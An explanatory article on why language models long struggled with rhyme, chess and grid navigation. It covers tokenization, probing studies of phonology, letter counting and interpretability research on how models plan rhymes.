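# Why language models long struggled with rhyme, board games and grid navigation

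## What a language model reads and computes, and the three failures

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes the start of a document or conversation, produces the next small piece, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete. Between 2020 and 2024, such models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, wrote fluent essays, working code and convincing parodies of famous authors. They also ended lines of verse on words that did not rhyme, made illegal chess moves and planned routes into obstacles on a board of thirty-six squares. Most of the explanations that researchers have proposed start from the form in which text enters the model and the amount of computation it does before each piece of output.

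### From a sentence to the next token

The example here is GPT-2 processing the words "The cat sat on the". OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and it is small by later standards. *Transformer Explainer* (2026), a teaching tool for non-experts, runs the model live in a web browser and shows each step.

Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. A token is often a whole word and sometimes a piece of one. GPT-2's tokenizer uses a fixed list of 50,257 tokens, which OpenAI built by repeatedly merging symbols that often appear side by side, a method called byte-pair encoding. It splits the example into five tokens, one for each word, and the last four include the space before the word. The model receives only each token's position in the list (464, 3797, 3332, 319, 262), not its letters.

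The model has a table with one row for every token in the list. Each row is a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers, and the smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per row. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar rows. The model looks up the five rows and adds a second vector to each one for the token's position in the text, so "cat" in second place has a different vector from "cat" in fifth.

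The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest GPT-2 and ninety-six in GPT-3. Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between tokens. luma.gl's *Inside a Transformer* explains that the model computes a "query" for each token and compares it with a "key" for that token and every earlier one, but not for later ones. Each token also has a third vector, its "value", and the better its key matches the query, the more of its value goes into the current token's vector. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

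The vector that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state. At first, the hidden state for the final "the" in the example contains little more than the identity of the word. By the last layer, it has to contain whatever the model will use to predict the next word, such as the fact that a cat is sitting on something. Researchers can't read this information directly from the numbers, so they use a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states to test whether they contain a given piece of information. For chess, they might collect hidden states from thousands of game records, note which piece stands on a certain square each time, and train the probe to identify the piece from the hidden state. If the probe succeeds on new games, the information is present. Testing whether the model uses it requires a separate experiment.

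After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into 50,257 scores, one for each token it could produce. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In the example, " floor", " bed" and " mat" might each get a substantial probability. The software running the model then picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token, and at temperature zero it picks the most probable one.

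A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces one next token. If the software picks " mat", it appends that token to the text, and the next pass starts from six tokens instead of five.

Two features of this cycle matter for rhyme, chess and grids. First, the model uses the same number of layers whether the next token is the obvious end of a stock phrase or the answer to a hard sum. A longer text gives every layer more tokens to compare but doesn't add layers. Second, the basic cycle doesn't let the model revise what it has written, so where a poet who gets stuck could rewrite the previous line, the model can only continue from it.

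### Training and chain of thought

The numbers in the table and the layers, known as weights, start out random. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous collection of text. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token a little more probable. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. At *p* = 0.9 the penalty is about 0.1, and at *p* = 0.1 it is about 2.3. This formula doesn't treat rhyme or the rules of chess differently from anything else in the text, so the model gets better at them only as far as they help it predict the next token.

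A model that has been through only this stage, often called a base or completion model, continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, as if continuing an exam sheet. Developers therefore train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the training program makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained this way. Developers can also reward correct answers when a program can check them, such as the result of a calculation.

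Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. It gets around part of the limit on a single forward pass. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so the model can spread a long calculation over hundreds of passes and write down interim results as it goes. At first, users got models to do this by asking or by putting worked examples in the prompt. Later, developers trained models to do it. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* describes o1, o3 and o4-mini as models trained to think for longer, with a long internal chain of thought before they respond. Such models are called reasoning models. The first, o1, appeared in late 2024, after the best-known failures at rhyme, chess and navigation.

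### A couplet, a castling move and a blocked path

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to a circle of early users in June 2020. The model was a brilliant mimic of poets and had no trouble defining a rhyme, but it was much worse at producing one. Many users tried to find a prompt that would make it rhyme fluently. They got familiar pairs, the stock of greeting-card verse, and the ability fell apart when they asked for rhymes to words of their own choosing. A made-up couplet shows the fault:

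> The harbour lamps burned low against the rain,
> And every ship came slowly to the shore.

"Shore" suits the scene and the meter, but it isn't a perfect rhyme. A perfect rhyme needs the same stressed vowel and the same sounds after it, as in "rain" and "chain", so a poet would have written "at anchor" instead.

Training on rhyming examples alone did not fix the problem. In 2021 Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on more than 2,000 limericks, a form whose third and fourth lines rhyme with each other. The model wrote lines that were too long and did not rhyme, and when it did produce a proper limerick, it had memorised it from the training set. This is weak evidence on its own, since GPT-2 was poor at many things. GPT-3's failure to rhyme is stronger evidence because GPT-3 had improved so much at almost every other kind of writing.

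The chess failure became a public joke in early 2023, when people set ChatGPT against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. In *Bot moves*, the grandmaster Luke McShane (2023) describes one such game. ChatGPT followed a standard line of the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest and most heavily analysed openings, then tried to castle with its own bishop still in the way. Castling moves the king and a rook in a single turn, and is legal only if the squares between them are empty. Later, queens jumped over knights and extra pieces appeared on the board. McShane repeated the experiment and got similar results, and the chatbot gave nonsensical explanations for its moves. Kotaku's *AI Enters Chess Battle, Cheats, Still Loses Badly* (2023) collected more examples, including a move that was possible only if the bishop did not exist.

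The chatbot played correctly as long as the game followed a sequence that occurs in countless records and broke down soon afterwards, as you would expect from a program that recalls common continuations and doesn't reliably track the board. But these were single games against a chatbot, and they turned out not to be representative of language models in general. In September 2023 the programmer Grant Slatton (2023) posted that GPT-4 in its chat form had failed at chess even with a description of the board and a chain of thought. He then tried a completion model, with a prompt in PGN, the standard text format for chess moves, made to look like the record of a grandmaster's game. The model beat Stockfish at a setting of about 1700 Elo, the level of a good club player, and never attempted an illegal move. In more extensive testing, *Debunking the Chessboard* put the completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct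 at around 1750 Elo but found illegal moves in 16% of its games.

Researchers measured navigation properly from the start. In *Can Large Language Models be Good Path Planners?*, Aghzal, Plaku and Yao (2023) gave GPT-4 six-by-six grids with one to five obstacles. The prompt described everything in words and coordinates, with the row first and both numbers counted from zero at the upper left. One task was, in effect, to go from (0,1) to (3,4) while avoiding the obstacle at (2,1). Three steps right and then three steps down is a valid route, but a route that begins with two steps down hits the obstacle.

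With fifteen solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reached the goal in 54% of cases. Another 34% of its paths left the grid or hit an obstacle, and 12% avoided both but ended in the wrong place. With five examples, the success rate was almost the same, at 52%. Adding written intermediate work to the examples helped more. Success rose to 76% when the examples gave the new position after every step, and to 79% when they began with reasoning about where the goal and obstacles were.

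A related error is using doors that do not exist. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models with CogEval*, described sets of connected rooms to eight models and asked for routes. The models could correctly list which rooms were connected, but when asked for a route through rooms arranged in dense clusters, they used nonexistent connections, went round in loops or took long detours. When asked for the shortest path to a room one cluster away, GPT-4 failed in all thirty runs at temperature zero and never scored above 10% at higher temperatures. *MANGO* (2024), a benchmark built on the mazes of text adventure games, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 occasionally made up places and connections.

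### Why this was surprising, and what might explain it

People tend to rank tasks by how hard they find them. Small children enjoy rhymes before they can read, and chess beginners learn in their first lesson that only the knight jumps over other pieces. Anyone who can pass a bar exam can also walk around an obstacle on a six-by-six board, so it was natural to expect the same of GPT-4 after OpenAI reported that it had passed a simulated bar exam.

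Experience with ordinary software also gave no warning that language models would fail at these tasks. The chess program Stockfish does not make illegal moves, and Aghzal and colleagues computed their correct routes with A*, a path-finding method from 1968. Language models thus failed at things that both people and older programs did easily.

All of these describe past models, and the three abilities have since improved by different amounts. For example, *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, no longer a recent model, reached 80–86% accuracy on mazes of five to seven squares a side when it used chain of thought and was given each maze as a list of connected squares.

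Researchers and users have proposed four main causes. First, tokens are chunks of spelling identified by arbitrary numbers, so the model learns how a word sounds only indirectly, from what other text reveals about it. Second, the fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps, such as successive updates of a chessboard, the model can complete before it must produce a token. Third, a grid becomes a single line of tokens, in which a square and the one directly below it may be far apart. Aghzal, Plaku and Yao (2024) suggested in *Look Further Ahead* that this is why GPT-4 did so badly on maps of 25 by 25 squares written out as rows of digits. Fourth, the training data and the prompt's format affect whether an ability shows up at all, as Slatton's two chess results suggest.

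The causes overlap, so no failure fits neatly under just one. GPT-4 moved into obstacles on the six-by-six boards even though it received the boards as coordinates, with no drawn map to flatten. Writing down each position helped a lot, which suggests that the problem here was limited computation per token at least as strongly as it suggests trouble with space.

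## How splitting text into tokens hides the sound of words

Tokenization affects rhyme more directly than the other three causes do, because tokens encode spelling rather than sound. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method for choosing tokens, is simple enough to run by hand.

### Byte-pair encoding on four words

Suppose the training text contains only four rhyming words: "night" nine times, "right" seven times, "bite" four times and "kite" once. The algorithm starts with single letters as tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, then counts again. If pairs tie, it merges the one that comes first.

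| Step | Merge | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | n i g h t, r i g h t, b i t e, k i t e |
| 1 | i + g | 16 | n ig h t, r ig h t, b i t e, k i t e |
| 2 | ig + h | 16 | n igh t, r igh t, b i t e, k i t e |
| 3 | igh + t | 16 | n ight, r ight, b i t e, k i t e |
| 4 | n + ight | 9 | night, r ight, b i t e, k i t e |
| 5 | r + ight | 7 | night, right, b i t e, k i t e |
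| 6 | i + t | 5 | night, right, b it e, k it e |
| 7 | it + e | 5 | night, right, b ite, k ite |
| 8 | b + ite | 4 | night, right, bite, k ite |

If merging stops here and the tokens are numbered in the order they arose, the nine letters are 1 to 9 and the eight merged tokens are 10 to 17. "Night" is 13, "right" is 14, "bite" is 17, and the rarest word, "kite", is 9 followed by 16. The four words rhyme, but no two share a number.

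To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, and these were chosen only by how frequently letters occur together. "Tight" becomes "t" and "ight" (5, 12), so it has no number in common with "night", which rhymes with it. "Eight" becomes "e" and "ight" (8, 12), so it shares a token with "tight" although the two don't rhyme.

Real tokenizers do this with far more text and tens of thousands of merges. They usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and a plain English letter takes one byte. *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* (Haslett and Cai, 2025) lists 100,256 tokens for GPT-4 and 199,998 for GPT-4o, about two and four times as many as for GPT-2. In GPT-2's list, "cat" and "sat" from the earlier example are numbers 3797 and 3332. Those numbers don't show that the words differ by one letter or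 that they rhyme. A shared token can also be misleading, since "baton" and "bathe" begin with the same GPT-4 token, "bat" with a space in front, but have different first vowels.

How a word is split also depends on its capitalization and the characters around it. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". A capital S changes the first token, and the word in capitals after an apostrophe becomes five entirely different tokens. The variants they list use 22 tokens in all, and a model has to learn that each sequence stands for the same word. Splits also vary between tokenizers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that *Antidisestablishmentarianism* takes from four to nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

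### Two layers between a word and its sound

English spelling obscures the sound of words even before a tokenizer splits them. "Cough" and "tough" end in the same four letters but don't rhyme, while "night" and "kite" rhyme but share only two letters. Someone who had learned English only from print would make mistakes with both pairs.

Tokens also hide how words are spelled. To rhyme "kite" with "night", a model needs to learn either the sound of each token directly, or which letters its tokens contain and how English pronounces them. Feeding the model single letters instead of tokens would not remove the problem of irregular English spelling. Finnish spelling closely matches pronunciation, so letters alone would be enough to identify most Finnish rhymes.

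Splitting words into tokens preserves their meaning better than their sound. Haslett and Cai found that, across 41 languages, words that share a token are closer in meaning, on average, than random pairs of words, and closer than pairs that share equally long strings of letters. This helps explain why models that struggled with rhyme could still write a good essay.

### The 2020 diagnosis of GPT-3

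The idea that byte-pair encoding was to blame for bad rhymes goes back to GPT-3's first outside users, in the summer of 2020. Their evidence was that rhyme, puns, alliteration, anagrams and acrostics (poems in which the first letters of the lines spell a word) had all improved only somewhat, lagging behind GPT-3's general progress, and all depend on letters or sounds inside words. On this account, GPT-3 could learn to rhyme only by memorising which tokens tend to occur together at the ends of lines. It followed that no prompt would make the model rhyme fluently, and that larger models would improve slowly, without a sudden jump.

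Users could test part of this by changing how they typed. When they put a space after every letter, the tokenizer had to give each letter its own token, and GPT-3 did better at anagrams. It could also write acrostics once the prompt exposed the relevant letters. Its arithmetic improved when users put commas in large numbers, which keeps the tokenizer from splitting them in unpredictable places.

Neither spacing out letters nor putting phonetic transcriptions at the ends of lines produced a comparable improvement in rhyme. The first result makes sense if spelling is a separate obstacle from tokenization. The second is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a transcription removes both obstacles. GPT-3 had learned the transcriptions of a fair number of words, but its training data probably contained very little verse written that way.

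The forecast about larger models was too pessimistic, since later ones learned to rhyme well while still reading byte-pair tokens. The diagnosis is more accurate as a claim that tokens make models need more time and training to learn rhyme. Developers still had good reason to keep byte-pair encoding. It can shrink a text to about a third of its length in characters, which helped a great deal when a model like GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, and better poems would have earned developers little.

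### Probing for rhyme

Six years later, Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, looked for information about rhyme in the models' hidden states. They collected 200 pairs of words that rhyme perfectly and 200 that don't. They left out rhyming pairs with the same last three letters, such as "procrastination" and "verification", because those can be identified from spelling alone.

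Liao and Shi ran each pair through a model and took the hidden state of the last token at six depths, from the input layer to the final one. At each depth they trained a linear probe, which multiplies every number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a rhyme if the total is high enough. A probe this simple can't compute pronunciation, so it can succeed only if the model has already computed most of what is needed to detect a rhyme. Each run used 320 pairs for training and 80 for testing, and they averaged the results of ten runs.

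They then repeated the test with a slash between letters, so that "boy" became "b/o/y" and the tokenizer had to treat each letter separately. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Normal text: input layer | Normal text: best layer | With slashes: input layer | With slashes: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 71.7 | 79.1 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 68.2 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 83.9 |
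| Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 80.8 | 55.8 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.4 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 79.8 | 56.3 | 85.1 |

Guessing gives 50%, and probes trained on random numbers in place of hidden states scored within two points of that. Slashes raised every model's best score. Commas and full stops worked about as well, so the slash has no special effect.

Comparing these scores with 50% overstates how well the models represent rhyme. At the input layer, attention has not yet moved any information between tokens, so the last token's vector contains nothing about the first word of the pair. No probe can judge a rhyme from that vector, yet the probe for Llama 3.1 scored 72.5%. The end of the second word must partly predict the answer, perhaps because the rhyming and non-rhyming lists contain different kinds of words. A fairer measure is how far a model's score rises above its score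 at the input layer. GPT-2 gained less than three points with normal text, so its hidden states held almost no information about whether two words rhyme, which fits its failure with limericks. Llama 3.1 gained 7 points with normal text and 29 with slashes. These gains are stronger evidence that tokens hide the sound of words than the comparison with 50% provides.

It is less clear why slashes help, because they both expose the letters and give the model more tokens, and therefore more computation, for each word. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models given text letter by letter rebuild representations of whole words in their layers and work from those. A model that scores higher with slashes may therefore be combining the visible letters with what it has already learned about the whole word, rather than sounding the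 word out.

When Liao and Shi asked models directly whether two words rhyme, slashes did not reliably improve the answers. The probes also tended to score highest 20–60% of the way through the layers and lower near the output. A model's hidden states can therefore contain more information about sound than its answers show.

### Syllables and meter

Metrical verse also needs the right number of syllables, with the stresses in the right places. Token counts are a poor guide to this. GPT-4's tokenizer treats the seven-syllable word "interdisciplinary" as one token, while Llama 3's splits the three-syllable "musical" into two, "mus" and "ical".

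Liao and Shi measure the mismatch with what they call the syllabification–tokenization alignment distance, or STAD. A word of *n* + 1 letters has *n* gaps between letters. For gap number *i*, let *bᵢ* be 1 if the tokenizer cuts there and 0 if it doesn't, and let *cᵢ* be 1 if a syllable ends there and 0 if not. Then

STAD = (|*b₁* − *c₁*| + … + |*bₙ* − *cₙ*|) / *n*,

which is the share of gaps where tokens and syllables disagree. For "musical":

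| Gap | m–u | u–s | s–i | i–c | c–a | a–l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables (mu-si-cal) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens (mus-ical) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows differ at three of the six gaps, so STAD is 0.5.

For each model, Liao and Shi compared 1,000 aligned words, with a STAD of zero, and 1,000 misaligned words, with a STAD above 0.25. They trained probes to predict the number of syllables and scored them by *R²*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. At the best layer, Llama 3.1 reached 0.94 on the aligned words and 0.79 on the misaligned ones, while GPT-2 reached 0.98 and 0.74.

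Part of this difference follows from the definition. If STAD is zero, every token is one syllable, so a probe that can read off the number of tokens also has the number of syllables. The difference was much smaller on a second task, predicting a word's phonemes, which doesn't offer this shortcut (0.39 against 0.35 for Llama 3.1, and no clear difference for Mistral). Badly placed cuts seem to make syllables harder to count without removing much of what a model has learned about pronunciation. Liao and Shi didn't test stress, which matters as much to meter as the syllable count. They also tested words on their own, whereas most words in a line of verse follow a space, which can change how the tokenizer cuts them.

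Liao and Shi suspect that tokenizers split some words worse than others because many languages share those words. "Musical" has relatives such as Czech *muzikál* and Turkish *müzikal*, and this variety may leave the tokenizer with letter combinations that don't match English syllables. For every tokenizer they checked, words whose tokens didn't line up with their syllables had more relatives in a database of shared vocabulary, but this is only a correlation.

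### How a model learns sounds from text

A text-only model can still learn a good deal about sound, because people often write about it. Dictionaries and encyclopedias print pronunciations next to words. Rhyming dictionaries list words by their endings, and song lyrics put rhymes at the ends of lines. Substitutions such as "nite" for "night" or "your" for "you're" are evidence that different token sequences sound alike. The model can learn spelling from word games, spelling lessons and transcripts of phone calls in which people spell out names. The model learns these things in training because they help it predict the next token.

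A model can store rhymes by memorising pairs of words or by connecting each word with a sound. A group of 50 words that all rhyme with each other contains 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and a model that memorises pairs needs most of them to appear in its training text. A model that connects each word with the sound they share needs only 50 connections, and can then produce pairs that were not in its training text. GPT-3 could produce greeting-card rhymes but failed on words that users chose themselves, which suggests that it had memorised pairs. Researchers have since found representations of phonemes inside Llama, which would allow the second method.

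Even so, the model has to learn these connections separately for each token. Rabe and colleagues counted eleven versions of "apple" in GPT-4's token list, with and without capitals, spaces and so on. Each has its own row in the model's table, and the model gets little practice with the rare ones.

Developers can also teach pronunciation directly. Liao and Shi trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 4,200 examples. Of these, 3,000 were ordinary questions and answers, in which they tagged up to two words in each question and began the answer with the phonetic transcriptions of those words. The other 1,200 covered rhymes, syllables and phonemes, with answers that reasoned from a transcription. For example, the model learned to decide whether "cat" and "hat" rhyme by first writing /kæt/ and /hæt/ and then comparing the endings. The training took less than five hours on two graphics processors.

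The new model did better on all three tasks when tested on words that were not in this training. Its scores fell slightly on two other tests, from 69.9% to 68.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 65.3% to 64.4% on a selection of subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The improvement may come as much from writing out the sounds as from learning more about them. Either way, the model kept its old tokenizer, so much of the difficulty must lie in how it uses what it has learned.

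### Counting letters

The best-known failure of this kind involves spelling rather than sound. In 2024, many people asked chatbots how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry", and the chatbots often answered two. Yank-Jacobs (2026) reports in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time. A model that receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" has to recall that the first token contains one R and the last contains two, and then add them up.

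Rabe and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that missing spelling is part of the cause. They trained pairs of models on identical text in the same order, but in one model of each pair they mixed the spelling of every token into its vector. At about 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), this raised the share of correct letter counts from 12.6% to 27.4%. The ordinary model found two Rs in "strawberry" and the altered one found three. The higher score is still poor, though, and neither model could spell any words backwards. Small models evidently also have trouble with the steps of counting and reversing letters, even when they have the spelling.

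Larger models show a similar mixture. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters could state how many letters a word has. Without a chain of thought, the models got 43 of 44 answers right for English words that are a single token, such as "terminal", but accuracy dropped to 46% for words of six or more tokens. With a chain of thought, accuracy fell less, from 100% to 75%.

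The models counted letters most accurately in single-token words, which should have been the hardest if tokens simply made letters invisible. The models had apparently memorised the lengths of common tokens and made mistakes when they had to combine several. For "undeclared", which has ten letters, Google's Gemma 4 received "unde", "cl" and "ared" and answered eleven. Words with many tokens also tend to be longer and rarer, which by itself would lower the score. Larger models did much better. With four examples in the prompt, the Qwen3.5 models went from 70% at 2 billion parameters to 96% at 27 billion, averaged over a set that included strings of random letters.

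Spelling the word out letter by letter usually solves the problem. Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* (2025) reproduces an answer in which a model lists the letters of "strawberry" one per line, checks each and finds Rs at positions 3, 8 and 9. Each letter is then a separate token that the model can read in later passes.

In 2026, everyday AI products were much better at counting letters but still not dependable. In April, OpenAI's ChatGPT account announced that the chatbot could finally count the Rs in "strawberry", but TechRadar (2026) reported that users promptly found it failed on "cranberry". In June, Google's AI Overview still gave answers that counted Ps in "Google". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models, including versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and found that they did hardly better than the 33% expected from random guessing. Many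 of them gave the same answer, usually "1", to nearly every question.

A case from September doesn't fit the token explanation so easily. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode says "seventeen" has three Es, even after correctly spelling the word aloud with all four. An OpenAI employee explained that voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a stronger one. The model's own output contained the letters, so either it miscounted them or it repeated its first answer.

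### Models that read bytes

The obvious remedy is to have the model read single characters or bytes instead of larger tokens. The main objection is that this takes much more computation. If a token averages four characters, a byte-level model has four times as many positions to process, and attention, which compares each position with all earlier ones, makes about sixteen times as many comparisons. Rabe and colleagues note that character-level models can match or beat token-based ones trained on the same data, but only with far more computation. Several designs reduce the computation by grouping characters inside the model, while *Bolmo* (2025) converts existing token-based models to byte-level ones.

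Liao and Shi ran their rhyme probe on one byte-level model, Google's ByT5. The version with 580 million parameters reached 81% at its best layer. This is better than the result for GPT-Neo with normal text, although GPT-Neo has almost five times as many parameters. It is about as good as the result for Llama 3, which is fourteen times the size of ByT5. Reading bytes seems to be an advantage for a model this small.

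Tokens don't seem to be the whole problem, since ByT5 should otherwise have come closer to 100%. English spelling is probably the main reason it didn't. ByT5 receives every letter of "night" and "kite" but still has to learn that "ight" and "ite" sound the same. The test makes this harder because Liao and Shi removed rhymes that share their last three letters, which a byte-level model could match most easily. ByT5 also trained on text in about a hundred languages, in which the same letters stand for different sounds. And a linear probe trained on 320 pairs may miss information that a more complex probe would find. With slashes, Llama 3.1 also received separate letters, and it reached 85% after far more training on English.

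## How models came to rhyme, and where verse still fails

To complete a rhyming couplet, a model has to identify words that rhyme and write a line that can sensibly end on one of them. A model that can do one can't always do the other. It may identify "chain" as a rhyme for "rain" and still write "every ship came slowly to the", where the obvious endings, such as "shore" and "quay", don't rhyme with "rain".

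### A map of sounds in a small Llama

Liao and Shi's probes showed that hidden states contain some information about whether two words rhyme. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) looked for representations of the individual sounds. They studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, and used words that its tokenizer keeps as single tokens.

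Each of these words enters the model as a row of 2,048 numbers. McLaughlin and colleagues trained a linear probe to turn the row into 44 yes-or-no answers, one for each common English phoneme. The probe predicted the right phonemes for about 96% of words. The same kind of probe, trained on a table of random numbers, did so for 42%, so part of the score doesn't depend on what Llama learned, but most of the gap between the two scores does. The rows come from the model's table, before any layer has run, so Llama stores the sounds of common words along with their identity. The probe predicts which phonemes a word contains but not their order, so it can't distinguish "cat" from "tack", which share all three phonemes but don't rhyme.

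To test whether Llama uses this information, they asked it for words that rhyme with "leet" and altered the row for "leet" before the first layer. The probe supplies a direction in the 2,048 numbers for each phoneme. If *E* is the word's row, *ξ* the direction for its own vowel and *μ* the direction for another vowel, the altered row is

*E* + *c*(*μ* − *ξ*),

where *c* sets the strength of the change. With the short "e" of "bed" as the new vowel, raising *c* shifted the model's predictions from words with an "ee" sound to words with a short "e".

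McLaughlin and colleagues next looked for the part of the model that carries the sound to the place where the rhyme is due. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The researchers gave Llama one prompt for a rhyme with "clean", which produced "keen", and another for a rhyme with "track", which produced "back". Then they copied the output of a single head from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how far the model's preference shifted from one rhyme to the other. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, head 13 in layer 12 scored 0.48. The next best component scored 0.19, and the average was 0.002.

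This head attends to the word that needs a rhyme and adds information about its sound at the last token, where the model is about to write. McLaughlin and colleagues call it a "phoneme mover head". When they converted its output into tokens, they got similar sounds in several scripts, such as a Hindi "een" for "clean". Two other heads with almost the same attention pattern act as backups, and Llama lost the ability to produce a rhyme as a single token only when they switched off all three. Even then it wrote two-token attempts at rhymes, such as "l" and "ush" for "plush", some of which worked.

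The head's outputs for 5,742 words also formed a rough map of the vowels. Phoneticians arrange vowels by tongue position, from front to back and from close (near the roof of the mouth) to open. In Llama, front vowels lay towards one end and back vowels towards the other, mostly in the right order of openness within each group. A few were out of place, including the vowel of "bit". Llama had never received recordings, so it must have learned this arrangement from text.

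A model can have such knowledge and still rhyme badly. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) found that the base version of the same Llama does not reliably produce rhyming couplets. When he converted its hidden states into tokens partway through its sixteen layers, rhyming words appeared but faded before the last layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, the rhyming words lasted until the output. Gemma rhymed 78% of the time when the prompt began with a finished couplet, but never when it contained only an opening line. Jacopin suspects that Llama has too few layers to keep a rhyme until the output, but he calls this a hypothesis because it rests on two models.

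### Planning the end of a line

A model could write a line without planning its ending and find a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose likely end words before starting the line and write towards one of them. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence of the second method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

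Hidden states are hard to interpret because each number in them helps represent many concepts. The researchers therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for part of the model that does roughly the same computation with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and ideally each one stands for something recognisable, such as rabbits or words that end in a certain sound. The researchers could then trace which features had contributed to the word "rabbit".

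The researchers traced the rhyme back to the newline, the token that marks the line break. There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining the sound of "grab it" with the sense of the sentence at the last moment. The "rabbit" features later helped to produce the final word. Through features active before comparisons, they also helped to produce "like", since a comparison is a convenient way to bring a rabbit into a sentence about hunger.

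A trace through a substitute model could be misleading, so the researchers intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison to a rabbit. They also tried suppressing both candidate words and adding a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

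In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended its line on the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line reads naturally but no longer rhymes, so the injected word took precedence over the rhyme. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some or Claude doesn't always plan.

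Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this on Claude, but several groups have tried simpler methods on open models. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states at the ends of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added a multiple of the difference to the hidden state at one token of a new poem. After a first line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". After the change, it favoured "enduring sun and rain". Applying the same method at the first line's last word changed the rhyme in every model, and in all but the models that were worst at rhyming, it worked about as often as the model normally rhymed.

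Maar and colleagues then tested whether the earlier words of the second line make its rhyme more likely. They deleted the first line and the final word, leaving for example "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model complete the line. All the models chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance, although nothing in the remaining text indicated a rhyme.

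This shows that the words before a rhyme lead up to it, but not that the model chose the rhyme at the line break. Adding the difference at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) got a similar result by activation patching. In Gemma 3 27B, they replaced the newline's hidden state at one layer with the state from a poem with a different rhyme, and 63% of the new lines used that rhyme. The same swap had almost no effect in Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters or Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion. A probe could still predict the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest of these models, but the models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead.

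Small models gave even less sign of early planning. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters responded to injected rhyme words only at the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme was due. In one test, injecting a word at the newline made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin had earlier reported replicating Anthropic's planning site in two of these models, but withdrew that part of the claim in July 2026. His transcoders were far smaller than Anthropic's and he found features by a different method, so he treats the result as limiting how far the original finding extends.

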